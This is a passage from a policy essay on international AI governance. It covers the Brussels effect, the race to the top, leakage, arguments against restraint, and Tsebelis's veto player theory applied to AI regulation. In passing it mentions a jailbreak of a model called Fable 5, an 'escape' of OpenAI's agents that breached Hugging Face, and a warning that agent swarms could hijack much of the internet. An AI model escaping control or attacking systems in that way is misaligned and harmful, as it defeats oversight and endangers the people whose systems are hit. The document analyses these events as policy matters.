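Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, also thinks that Europe's influence will come from evaluation, documentation and incident reports rather than headline bans. If these followed a common format, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use a European evaluation without repeating it, and a company could prepare one set of documents instead of five. He expects this to appeal most to countries that import AI, because those that want to build it may prefer their own systems. The countries that develop frontier AI are therefore the least likely to adopt Europe's.

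### Copying between legislatures

Governments can also copy a foreign law directly, perhaps because they think it is well designed or hope it will make trade easier. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that this can be easier when companies already obey similar rules abroad, because the new law then adds less of a burden.

So far governments have copied the AI Act less than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identified Peru as an exception, with two AI laws that resemble the EU's, and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU. By July 2026 sixteen of them had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding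 law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. The EU and Brazil together had 44 of the 85 binding provisions.

Governments also change the rules they borrow. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. South Korea set its threshold ten times higher, and a model must meet two other conditions before the rules apply. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be above the EU threshold but exempt in South Korea.

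Crum thinks regulators facing so much uncertainty will watch one another's experiments and borrow what works, rather than adopt the EU's rules wholesale. This is close to what Ostrom hoped for. It also makes a bad rule somewhat less likely to spread everywhere. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argued that the AI Act relies too heavily on product-safety law to protect fundamental rights, so countries that copied it would copy that weakness too.

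### The race to the top

When one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, competition can push others to adopt it without any law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top" in a follow-up, quoted by thezvi, to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

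This should work best when outsiders can see the practice, enough recruits or customers care about it, and rivals can copy it easily. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves the industry. Thezvi adds that recruits may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them because they want the job.

Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, is a good test of this view. OpenAI soon made the same promise, but it's easier for a rival to match an announcement than the practice behind it. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in without giving them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

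Thezvi's more basic objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He doesn't think this is a good bargain, because he considers even the best current safety practices inadequate. Amodei doesn't claim that competition will produce a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. He also says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

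### Why testing spreads more easily than delay

Suppose a company earns 20 per cent of its profits in Europe. If European law required tests that cost 1 per cent of its worldwide profits, it would do the tests rather than leave. But if the law required it to slow frontier development, and rivals elsewhere took enough customers to cut its worldwide profits by 30 per cent, it would do better to leave. The figures are invented, but in general a company will accept a rule only if obeying it costs less than losing the market.

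In one respect, slower development is ideally suited to the Brussels effect. A company can't develop its best model slowly for Europeans and quickly for everyone else, so a European speed limit would apply worldwide or not at all. But complying would put the company at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would be smaller if the same rule held back its rivals, but those with few European customers could ignore it.

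Ordinary rules about what companies may sell wouldn't necessarily slow development either, since a company could train its next model while it waited for approval. The EU does have some power over developers. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph explained that from 2 August the European Commission's AI Office could demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Fines of that size are large enough to make a company hand over documents, but it might prefer even the maximum fine to losing its lead.

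Competition between companies is similarly biased towards going ahead. A company can win back recruits who cared about a rival's safety tests by copying those tests, but if it copies a rival's pause, it gives up its chance to overtake. Pauses like OpenAI's after the Hugging Face breach therefore put little pressure on other companies to follow.

Testing and disclosure requirements place little burden on companies, which also makes them easier to satisfy on paper. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and kept a separate policy of its own. Thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". He also doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that would be hard for a determined company to game.

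Testing can still lead to stronger restraint if somebody acts on the results, as the US government did with the Fable 5 jailbreak. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the 20 jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings, so a body that found a model to be dangerous would usually have to persuade another authority to intervene.

### Displacement

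Restraint in one place may move the work to another. Climate researchers call this leakage, and Ostrom described two ways it can happen. A European manufacturer may move production to a country with looser emissions limits. Restrictions on logging may raise the price of timber, which encourages people to cut down forests elsewhere.

An AI company that slows down may lose researchers and investors to one that doesn't. Its customers may also buy from a competitor, which can then spend the money on its next model.

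How much this matters depends on who takes over the work. If half of it moves to an equally careful developer and the rest is not done, the danger falls by half. If half moves to a developer whose work is twice as dangerous, the danger stays the same, and if more than half moves there, the danger rises. Grace addressed a version of this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that campaigns to slow AI would mainly affect the United States and the most careful companies, leaving reckless companies to build advanced AI first.

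Grace replied that very different countries have adopted similar precautions for other technologies, so caution about AI may spread, and not only AI development. Even a delay of a year or two could be useful, because it would give researchers more time to work on safety and public opinion more time to change. She also built a model in which a player facing a rival who cares only about speed still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of the benefit reaches the rival. This result depends on the rival using the safety research, which a company in a hurry may not do if it would cause delay.

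Displacement weakens rules about sales much less than rules about development. A developer that moves from California to Singapore must still obey European law to sell in Europe, but it escapes any Californian limit on how it trains its models. The effect of a limit on development therefore depends heavily on who adopts it. Twenty countries without a frontier developer could adopt the same limit and barely affect the frontier, while an American limit would hold back the companies now in the lead, at least until Chinese developers caught up.

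## The view that restraint ought to be hard to impose

Both views so far treat restraint as worth having and differ over how a divided world might achieve it. Other people think it should be hard to impose. They argue that societies learn about dangers by running into small ones, that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and that an authority able to halt all AI development would itself be a threat. Many also believe that restraint would hold back only those who agreed to it.

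### Learning from error

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", a default rule that lets people try out a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Under this rule, society deals with other problems as they appear. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to stop the work.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already supplied much of the reasoning in *Trial Without Error* (1979), just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He rejected the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes, which he thought would have stopped the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, he argued, and later ones improve because people have seen the early ones fail. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out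 one hypothetical danger after another.

Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harms, with resilience, the capacity to recover from unforeseen ones. Resources spent on anticipation are not available for resilience. The expense of guarding against everything also makes it harder for small organisations to compete, which leaves more of the work to large ones. He expected large organisations to respond to a surprise slowly and all in the same way, which would make a catastrophe more likely. In a later book, *Searching for Safety*, he held that resilience is usually the better strategy.

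Avoiding one danger can also mean accepting a worse one. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, gives the example of needless precautions that make air tickets more expensive, so more people drive instead. The reviewer adds that people generally become safer as they get richer. A rule that costs consumers $50 million for each life it saves may therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

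The American Enterprise Institute (2024) applied Wildavsky's reasoning to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. The bill seemed to depend on a government committee being able to choose the right safety measures in advance.

This view has some merit. People learned something from both the Fable 5 jailbreak and the escape of OpenAI's agents, and the harm was bearable. But a trial is useful only if someone has time to study it before the next one, and frontier models come out in quick succession. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Amodei wants a compulsory waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, so that people have time to study it. Someone who believes in learning from error could support that delay while still opposing advance approval.

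### Errors that nobody can correct

Wildavsky recognised that trial and error works only for people who survive their errors, and he described the choice between anticipation and resilience as a matter of balance. In his 1979 letter he still wanted to guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils, and he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society that felt so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

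Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose each new generation of AI models has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If society can recover from any of these accidents, 20 generations will bring about two of them on average, and each will have something to teach. If one accident in ten is beyond recovery, each generation has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one such disaster in 20 generations is

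1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

Lessons from the smaller accidents would lower that figure, but only if they came early enough and also applied to the larger ones.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI developers are already too close to an irreversible disaster to learn by experiment. He compares them to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he first took Amodei to be proposing about 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks the figure is closer to 85. Häggström's comparison assumes that there is a precipice and that the driver will get no warning of it, which the other side doubts.

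The argument from knowledge therefore depends on whether AI will do recoverable damage before it does irrecoverable damage, and whether the earlier damage will be similar enough to serve as a warning. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the hopeful answer, because it exposed a serious problem without causing a disaster. But Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents could have built a network of hijacked computers controlling much of the internet.

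### Mavericks who were right

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's principle of conformity asks people who could act alone to defer more to the group. In their 2013 draft, they admitted that it could have required Galileo to stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, because the Catholic Church objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses this admission and argues that people should usually be left free to act alone.

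The post quotes their later concession that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom existing institutions tried to suppress. They also explained how this could be consistent with the curse, which makes a group too ready to act. Other forces may have made people too reluctant, partly offsetting the curse. The post's examples include loyalty to friends, the wish to conform, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It concludes that because these forces are still at work, a general rule of deference would slow progress in almost every field.

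The post's examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. These are poor evidence about AI, because people remember doctors who defied their colleagues and were right but have mostly forgotten those whose defiance killed patients. A commenter also points out that the unilateralist's curse describes people who share the same goals. Galileo and the Church had different goals, so his case doesn't show what happens when well-meaning people disagree about the facts.

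Another of the post's heroes, Stanislav Petrov, was a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and didn't report an attack. He acted alone, but he chose restraint. His case supports protecting an engineer who refuses to launch a model at least as well as it supports protecting the company that wants to launch it.

Unilateral acts can also carry an unacceptable risk even when most of them turn out well. If 99 acts each bring a gain of 1 and the hundredth causes a loss of 1,000, people would have been better off without any of them. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether modern technology has made such losses possible. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had done nothing, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some inventions could now end human history. Another replied that people in every age could have claimed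 that their time was different, and that earlier upheavals had not turned out really badly for humanity in general. That record is only weakly reassuring, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to consider the record.

The post allows for more caution about weapons technology, where it says people widely understand the potential harms. So its argument applies to frontier AI only if building a more capable model is more like publishing a scientific theory than sharing a weapon. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that people form their opinions independently but make important decisions together. Under that arrangement, Galileo would still have been free to argue his case, but an AI developer could not decide alone to build a more capable model.

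### The danger of a power to halt

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that a government agency be able to block the training or use of models that are too capable for their safeguards. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Le Pogam complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

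Even honest officials make mistakes, and one body deciding alone is more likely to pass a harmful restriction than several that must all agree. Dishonest officials could do worse by blocking the models of companies that had offended them, or by halting all development except the government's own.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, is more worried about delay and companies gaining control of their regulator. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called an earlier plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted that China would win as a result. In 2025 Sacks accepted that loss of control was a legitimate concern but thought people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence.

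Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors would come from a small circle of organisations with close ties to Anthropic, which could influence the oversight of its rivals. It also reports a claim that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use, and so would apply to much smaller companies. If these claims are right, they are good reasons to raise the threshold and keep auditors independent, but they don't show that nobody should inspect frontier companies.

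In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) makes a more careful case against a central regulator. He notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He is more concerned about the many professions whose work AI threatens, such as medicine, law and teaching. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful. They might demand, for instance, that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with professional work.

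Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misused their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball also expects them to be better funded than a public agency. For example, the US bureau that enforces chip export controls has outdated computers and too little money, even though both parties support its work.

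This differs from permissionless innovation. Ball thinks that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse, and that the frontier is the wisest place to build safeguards. But the least careful developer could decline to join, and certifiers who compete for customers may be tempted to be lenient, though Ball includes measures against this. The legal protection is also controversial. Amodei, in a passage quoted by thezvi, says that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have complied with safety law.

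Refusing to create a regulator doesn't eliminate concentrated power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this power currently lies with a handful of companies racing for customers and investment. The US government also forced Fable 5 off the market without a general licensing law. A statute that specified when officials could block a model, and gave the company a right of appeal, might limit their discretion more than the present arrangement does.

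The fear of giving officials the power to halt AI development is most persuasive to someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or that officials would never give the power up. If a catastrophe is fairly likely and a later government could lift a mistaken ban, the ban is the smaller risk.

### Slowing only the people who agree

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, former US under secretary for science Steven Koonin argues that limits on development would fail and could leave the world worse off. He doesn't claim that obstacles to restraint are good in themselves. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, in hiring or medicine for example, but says that limiting the creation of more capable systems is much harder.

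The first is verification. Nuclear weapons need large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but laboratories that make DNA to order can at least screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI gives inspectors nothing comparable, since a rented cluster of computers training a 70-billion-parameter model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. The second is self-interest. States keep agreements while they give up little by doing so, and AI could bring military as well as economic advantages. The third is that AI has many good uses. Giving up nuclear weapons disappointed few of a country's citizens, but oncologists, farmers and teachers would oppose a government that held back AI.

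Koonin would therefore require American companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and accidents, and to share those records confidentially with a government body. He prefers this to requiring approval before release. He would also spend more on defences against AI-enabled attacks and on research into how models work, and seek narrow treaties on threats such as AI-designed biological weapons.

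Koonin's point about verification is weakest for frontier models. A 70-billion-parameter model is modest, and Ball, who shares Koonin's doubts about central regulation, points out that there is "no frontier AI without frontier compute". The chips needed are physical objects and among the hardest things in the world to make. Koonin's other two points are stronger, although a state that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to keep an agreement.

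President Trump has made the argument about competition more bluntly, dismissing the September campaign to pace the frontier by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He has also cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His June 2026 executive order invited companies to share models with federal evaluators but ruled out compulsory licensing. Koonin reports that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership.

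In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) shares the worry about rival states but draws a different conclusion. He thinks tighter controls on chip exports could preserve America's lead, giving its companies time to be careful. Koonin instead sees keeping the lead as a goal in itself, because he would rather have democracies at the frontier than unaccountable governments.

Which of them is right depends on what the main danger is. If it is what a hostile government would do with powerful AI, slowing down is risky whenever a rival might catch up. If it is losing control of the AI, an American company in a hurry could cause the disaster as easily as a Chinese one. Some of Amodei's critics think the danger of losing control calls for much more than he proposes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Representative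 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

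## What veto players protect: two meanings of the status quo

Either chamber of Congress or the President could block the Casar and Sanders bill. They could also block a bill to abolish an existing limit on AI, so veto points do not always help AI developers. Veto players protect the status quo, which can mean either the law as written or what AI companies are doing under it. The difference matters a great deal when the technology changes faster than the law.

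### How a veto player blocks change

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, wanted to compare how easily different countries can change their policies. Political scientists had usually compared presidential systems with parliamentary ones, or two-party systems with multi-party ones. Tsebelis instead asked whose consent a change requires and what each of these veto players wants. Some, like the American President, get their power from a constitution. Others are parties in a coalition government, whose partners can't easily ignore them.

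The bodies in the earlier table on approving AI development all had the same goal but sometimes misjudged how to reach it. Tsebelis's veto players know what they want, but their goals differ.

AI policies can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits on frontier development) to 10 (a complete ban). Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and likes other policies less the further they are from that point. A player with an ideal point of 4 is indifferent between 2 and 6, because both are two units away. If the present policy is 2, that player will accept anything between 2 and 6 and veto everything else. More generally, a player whose ideal point x is above the status quo q prefers any policy between q and 2x − q to q.

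Suppose the present policy is at 2 on a scale, and three veto players have ideal points of 4, 6 and 9. The player at 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6, the player at 6 anything between 2 and 10, and the player at 9 anything above 2. All three therefore prefer any policy between 2 and 6 to the present one. Tsebelis calls this set of policies the winset of the status quo.

Which of these policies they adopt depends on who makes the proposal. If the player at 9 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose something just below 6, the strictest policy that the player at 4 would accept. If the player at 4 makes the offer, it can propose 4.

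Suppose a fourth veto player joins, with an ideal point of 1.5. It thinks the present policy is slightly too strict and will accept only policies between 1 and 2. The other three will accept only policies above 2. The winset is empty, so the policy stays at 2 even though three of the four players want it to be much stricter.

Political scientists use the term "core" for the set of policies that veto players can't unanimously agree to change. On a single scale, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest. With the original three players it runs from 4 to 9, so they can agree to change the present policy of 2. The fourth player extends the core down to 1.5, so it now includes the present policy, and the four can't all agree to change it.

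### Why the number of veto players can mislead

Adding a veto player can never make change easier, because everyone who had to agree before must still agree. But it may not make change harder. The winset of the players at 4, 6 and 9 runs from 2 to 6. A new player with an ideal point of 5 would accept anything between 2 and 8, so adding it would not shrink the winset. Removing the player at 6 would not change the winset either.

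In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) describes the absorption rule, under which a veto player whose ideal point lies between those of the others adds no further obstacle. If a proposal would move policy from 2 to 5, the midpoint is 3.5, and any player whose ideal point is above 3.5 will prefer 5 to 2. Players at 4 and 9 are both above the midpoint, so any player between them is too and will also prefer 5.

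The distance between veto players can matter more than their number. Suppose policies are placed on a scale where higher numbers are stricter, the present policy is at 8, and two veto players have ideal points of 4 and 6. They can agree to replace the present policy with anything between 4 and 8. If the second player's ideal point were 9 instead, that player would reject anything looser than 8 and the first would reject anything stricter, so they would be deadlocked.

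The number of bodies with a say over AI is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to change the law. Ten committees with similar views may be no more of an obstacle to a bill than one, while a single committee with unusual views may stop it altogether. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, adds that many veto players with very different views will keep policy stable, but that having only one does not guarantee change, since a government free to change the law may be content with it.

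Many veto players are groups, such as legislatures, whose members can form different majorities. Tsebelis treats such a group as roughly equivalent to one person at its political centre. If the status quo is a distance d from that centre, every policy that a majority prefers to it lies within d + 2r of the centre, where r is the radius of the yolk, a small central region that is usually smaller in larger groups. A legislature can therefore accept somewhat more changes than one person in the same position could. Requiring a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one reduces the number of possible changes.

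Veto players also care about more than one issue, which may let them strike a deal. Suppose the four players at 1.5, 4, 6 and 9 also decide how much to spend on public AI research. Spending is now at 2 on a similar scale, and all four want it at 6. A package that raised strictness to 4 and spending to 5 would leave the player at 1.5 about 2.7 units from its ideal combination, compared with 4.0 now. The other three would also be better off, so the package would pass. Players deadlocked over strictness alone may therefore still be able to agree, but this deal works only if the player at 1.5 cares enough about research.

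### Does the theory fit the evidence?

For the main test in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) counted significant laws on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. As he expected, governments that contained more parties with more distant views produced fewer of these laws. However, he had only 75 laws to count.

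Evidence about public spending is more relevant to the dispute over AI. Some economists expected governments with many veto players to run large deficits, because each player would want to protect its own spending and leave the others to make cuts. This closely resembles the argument that AI developers keep going because none wants to slow down alone. Tsebelis instead predicted that these governments would keep doing whatever they had done before.

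He cites work by Robert Franzese, who found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing deficit levels, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern across 87 countries, with federal systems tending to keep inflation low in developed countries and high in developing ones. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that vetoes were the cause. But Switzerland's low deficits do count against the idea that having many veto players always makes restraint harder.

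In a much larger test, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) collected about 5,600 important economic and social reforms from 13 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. They found no support for the theory when they treated all types of government alike. But coalitions that needed every one of their parties to keep a majority introduced fewer reforms when their most distant parties were further apart, as the theory predicts. Governments of all kinds introduced more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when existing policy was further from what they wanted.

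One likely reason for the mixed results is that Tsebelis counts every party in a government as a veto player. Kaare Strøm, another political scientist, doubted that a small party could block its partners if they would still have a majority without it. Tsebelis also leaves out the opposition parties whose votes a minority government needs. Those parties may reject a change they would like, to keep the government from taking credit for it. This last objection is more serious, because it means a proposal can fail even when every veto player prefers its content to the existing law.

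Critics have also questioned the theory's application to the United States. David Mayhew found that the American government passed about as many significant laws when the two parties shared control as when one party controlled it alone. Tsebelis replied that most important bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so they usually need some support from both parties anyway. His answer is plausible, but it shows how easy it is to identify the decisive veto player after the event.

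The disagreement about coalition parties matters less where a constitution specifies whose consent a law requires. But constitutional vetoes aren't always permanent. Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished some of theirs, while those in Australia and Germany have lasted (Ganghof and Eppner 2016).

On the whole, the evidence supports a modest version of the theory, in which people who must all agree find it harder to change a policy when they want very different things. This evidence gives no reason to think that they will favour development over restraint, or the reverse. Tsebelis doesn't say whether stability is good or bad, because he thinks that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

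### When the law stands still and the technology doesn't

Tsebelis remarked in 1995 that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because things don't always stay as they were when veto players fail to agree. The distinction matters for AI. Suppose a law allows companies to train any model they like as long as they publish a safety report. If the veto players never agree to amend it, the law will be the same in five years, but the models almost certainly won't be. Where the law permits development, vetoes that block changes to the law therefore allow the technology to keep changing.

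The political scientist Jacob Hacker described a similar process in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He wanted to explain why Americans had become less protected against misfortune although Congress had left most of the big social programmes in place. Part of his explanation was that the risks people faced had changed and the programmes had not kept up. Many employers, for example, had cut back on health insurance or replaced guaranteed pensions with savings accounts whose value depended on the stock market. He called this "drift", a change in what a rule achieves because the world has changed and the rule has not.

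Drift can be deliberate. Hacker argued that opponents of the welfare state often lacked the votes to dismantle a programme but could weaken it by blocking updates. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour after 2009 while prices kept rising, so its purchasing power fell. Opponents of a higher minimum wage could therefore get part of what they wanted without passing a law.

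If a safety law is becoming out of date, an AI company that dislikes it only needs to find one veto player who will refuse to amend it. The company doesn't need to persuade anybody to repeal it.

Drift can also make a law stricter. A rule that applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations will cover more models as companies use more computing power. But if better methods allow someone to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that, the rule will not cover it. The same threshold can therefore become too strict for ordinary models and too lax for dangerous ones. Whether deadlock favours AI developers depends partly on what a law that stays unchanged measures.

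Deadlock in the legislature also lets judges and officials change how a law works. Suppose everyone had taken a law to require 2 on the scale of strictness, and officials decide that it requires 5. The veto players at 1.5, 4, 6 and 9 can't agree to reverse that decision, because 5 is inside the core. Nor could they reverse a looser interpretation, as long as it was no lower than 1.5. Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain why the US Supreme Court could make changes as large as ordering the desegregation of schools. A court or an agency can therefore impose restraint that the legislature would never have passed, as long as the law is vague enough to allow it and no higher court objects.

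### How drift can end a deadlock

Suppose the four veto players still can't agree to change a policy of 2, so the law stays the same, but AI changes so much that the law now achieves only what a policy of 0 would have achieved before. The law might, for instance, require safety tests designed for chatbots, which reveal very little about systems that carry out AI research. The players now have to compare any new proposal with 0.

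The player at 1.5 used to want a looser policy but now wants a stricter one. It will accept anything up to 3, because 3 and 0 are both 1.5 units from its ideal point. The player at 4 will accept anything up to 8, and the other two will accept any increase. All four therefore prefer any policy between 0 and 3 to what they have, which ends the deadlock. This fits Tsebelis's observation that even veto players with widely different views can replace an "anachronistic" status quo if they all want to move in the same direction.

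However, the player whose ideal point is 1.5 won't accept any tightening until the law's effect has fallen below 1.5, and at first it will accept very little.

| What the existing law achieves | What all four players would prefer to it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Nothing |
| 1 | Anything between 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | Anything between 0.5 and 2.5 |
| 0 | Anything between 0 and 3 |

Without the fourth player, the others could have agreed on a policy of almost 6 at the start. The fourth player forces them to wait until the law has become useless, and then keeps them from going above 3. An accident that a policy of 4 could have prevented might happen before they act, or even afterwards.

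The table also shows that supporters of strict rules may get a better law by waiting. If they compromise when the law's effect has fallen to 1, they can get no more than 2, but if they hold out until it has fallen to 0, they may get 3. Waiting would be reckless if AI could cause irreversible harm in the meantime.

Drift might not win over the reluctant player either. The calculation assumes that this player notices the law has stopped working and still wants a policy of 1.5. If it thinks the new AI systems are harmless, it may see nothing to correct. Its ideal point may also fall as more voters and businesses come to depend on the technology.

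### What happens if nobody agrees

Drift changes the result of disagreement without anyone voting for it, but legislators can also choose that result in advance. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) showed how much this matters when an official proposes a public budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level fixed beforehand, known as the reversion point.

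Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of $100 million and the reversion point is $80 million. That voter will accept anything up to $120 million. If the reversion point is $40 million, the voter will accept anything up to $160 million, because a budget $60 million too large is no worse than one $60 million too small. An official who wants to spend as much as possible therefore benefits from a reversion point that voters dislike. The player at 1.5 accepted a policy of 3 for the same reason once the alternative was 0.

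Real budgets have different reversion points. In some countries, last year's spending continues if the legislature fails to agree on a new budget. In the United States, much of the government's funding runs out and some agencies have to close. Refusing to agree is therefore a much stronger threat in the United States, although each side has the same veto in both systems.

Prior licensing would change the reversion point for AI. Suppose nobody may train a new frontier model until the four veto players agree on the conditions. If they don't agree, the result is a ban, which is 10 on the scale. The player at 9 now has the strongest position, because it will reject anything looser than 8. The other three want much looser rules, but they all prefer 8 to a ban.

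| If the four players don't agree | What they can agree on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy stays at 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| The law's effect has drifted to 0 | Anything between 0 and 3 | No stricter than 3 |
| Training is banned | Anything between 8 and 10 | At least as strict as 8 |

In these examples, the players keep the same views and the same power to say no. The default rule alone determines whether that power helps those who want to go ahead or those who want to hold back. This strongly supports the suspicion that dispersed authority is often blamed for what the default rule causes.

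Most licensing systems are less extreme. A legislature usually lets one agency grant licences, as governments have done for nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops. Vetoes in the legislature then make it hard to abolish the licensing system, but they don't stop the agency from approving every application. The bias towards restraint is much stronger if several bodies must approve each model. Licensing also doesn't eliminate drift. If the law requires a licence only for training a new model, a company might make an existing one much more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time.

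Changing the default rule to licensing would make restraint easier to keep but no easier to introduce, because supporters must first get licensing through the existing veto points. If the current law is a permissive one at 2, the player at 1.5 would reject licensing for the same reason it rejects any other tightening.

Expiry dates also change the reversion point. Suppose the four players inherit a limit at 6 from an earlier government. If the limit is permanent, it will survive, because the players at 6 and 9 will veto anything looser. If it expires and the policy returns to 0, the player at 1.5 can block renewal at anything above 3. This is roughly what happened to the American ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons". Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and it expired in 2004 without its opponents having to repeal it.

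An expiring limit may still be better than none. People who are unsure how dangerous AI is may accept a temporary limit but not a permanent one, because they know the temporary one will end if their fears turn out to be exaggerated. A temporary limit should also appeal to those who share Wildavsky's belief in learning from experience. But it means that those who want to keep the limit, rather than those who want to end it, must win the next vote.

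The effect reverses if the permission expires instead. Suppose a law allows companies to train frontier models for three years, after which they must stop unless the legislature renews the law. Supporters of development would then have to win over every veto player, and the player at 9 could hold out for a policy of at least 8.

That threat may be less effective in practice than on the scale. As the deadline approached, companies would warn of lost jobs and of foreign rivals with no such deadline, and even the player at 9 might agree to a short extension, then to another at the next deadline. An expiring permission restrains AI only if at least one veto player is willing to let it lapse.

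## Do veto points block loosening as well as tightening? The United States, 2024 to 2026

In theory, a veto point protects a strict law as well as a lax one. American AI policy since 2024 offers a test, because some politicians have tried to impose new rules on AI developers while others have tried to remove rules or stop the states from making more.

### The pivots in Congress

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate (cloture), so 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate on it (a filibuster). Overriding a President's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the deciding vote on a bill is therefore the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that gives the bill a simple majority.

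Senators can be ranked from the one who wants the strictest AI law to the one who wants the laxest. A bill to tighten the law needs the support of everyone up to the 60th senator, who is the filibuster pivot. If the President opposes the bill, it needs everyone up to the 67th, the veto pivot. A bill to loosen the law also needs 60 senators, counted from the other end, but it doesn't need 67 if the President supports it.

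In the model, as Magazinnik describes it in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the median legislator, whose views are in the middle, first proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The filibuster pivot then blocks the bill or lets it through. If it gets through, the President signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

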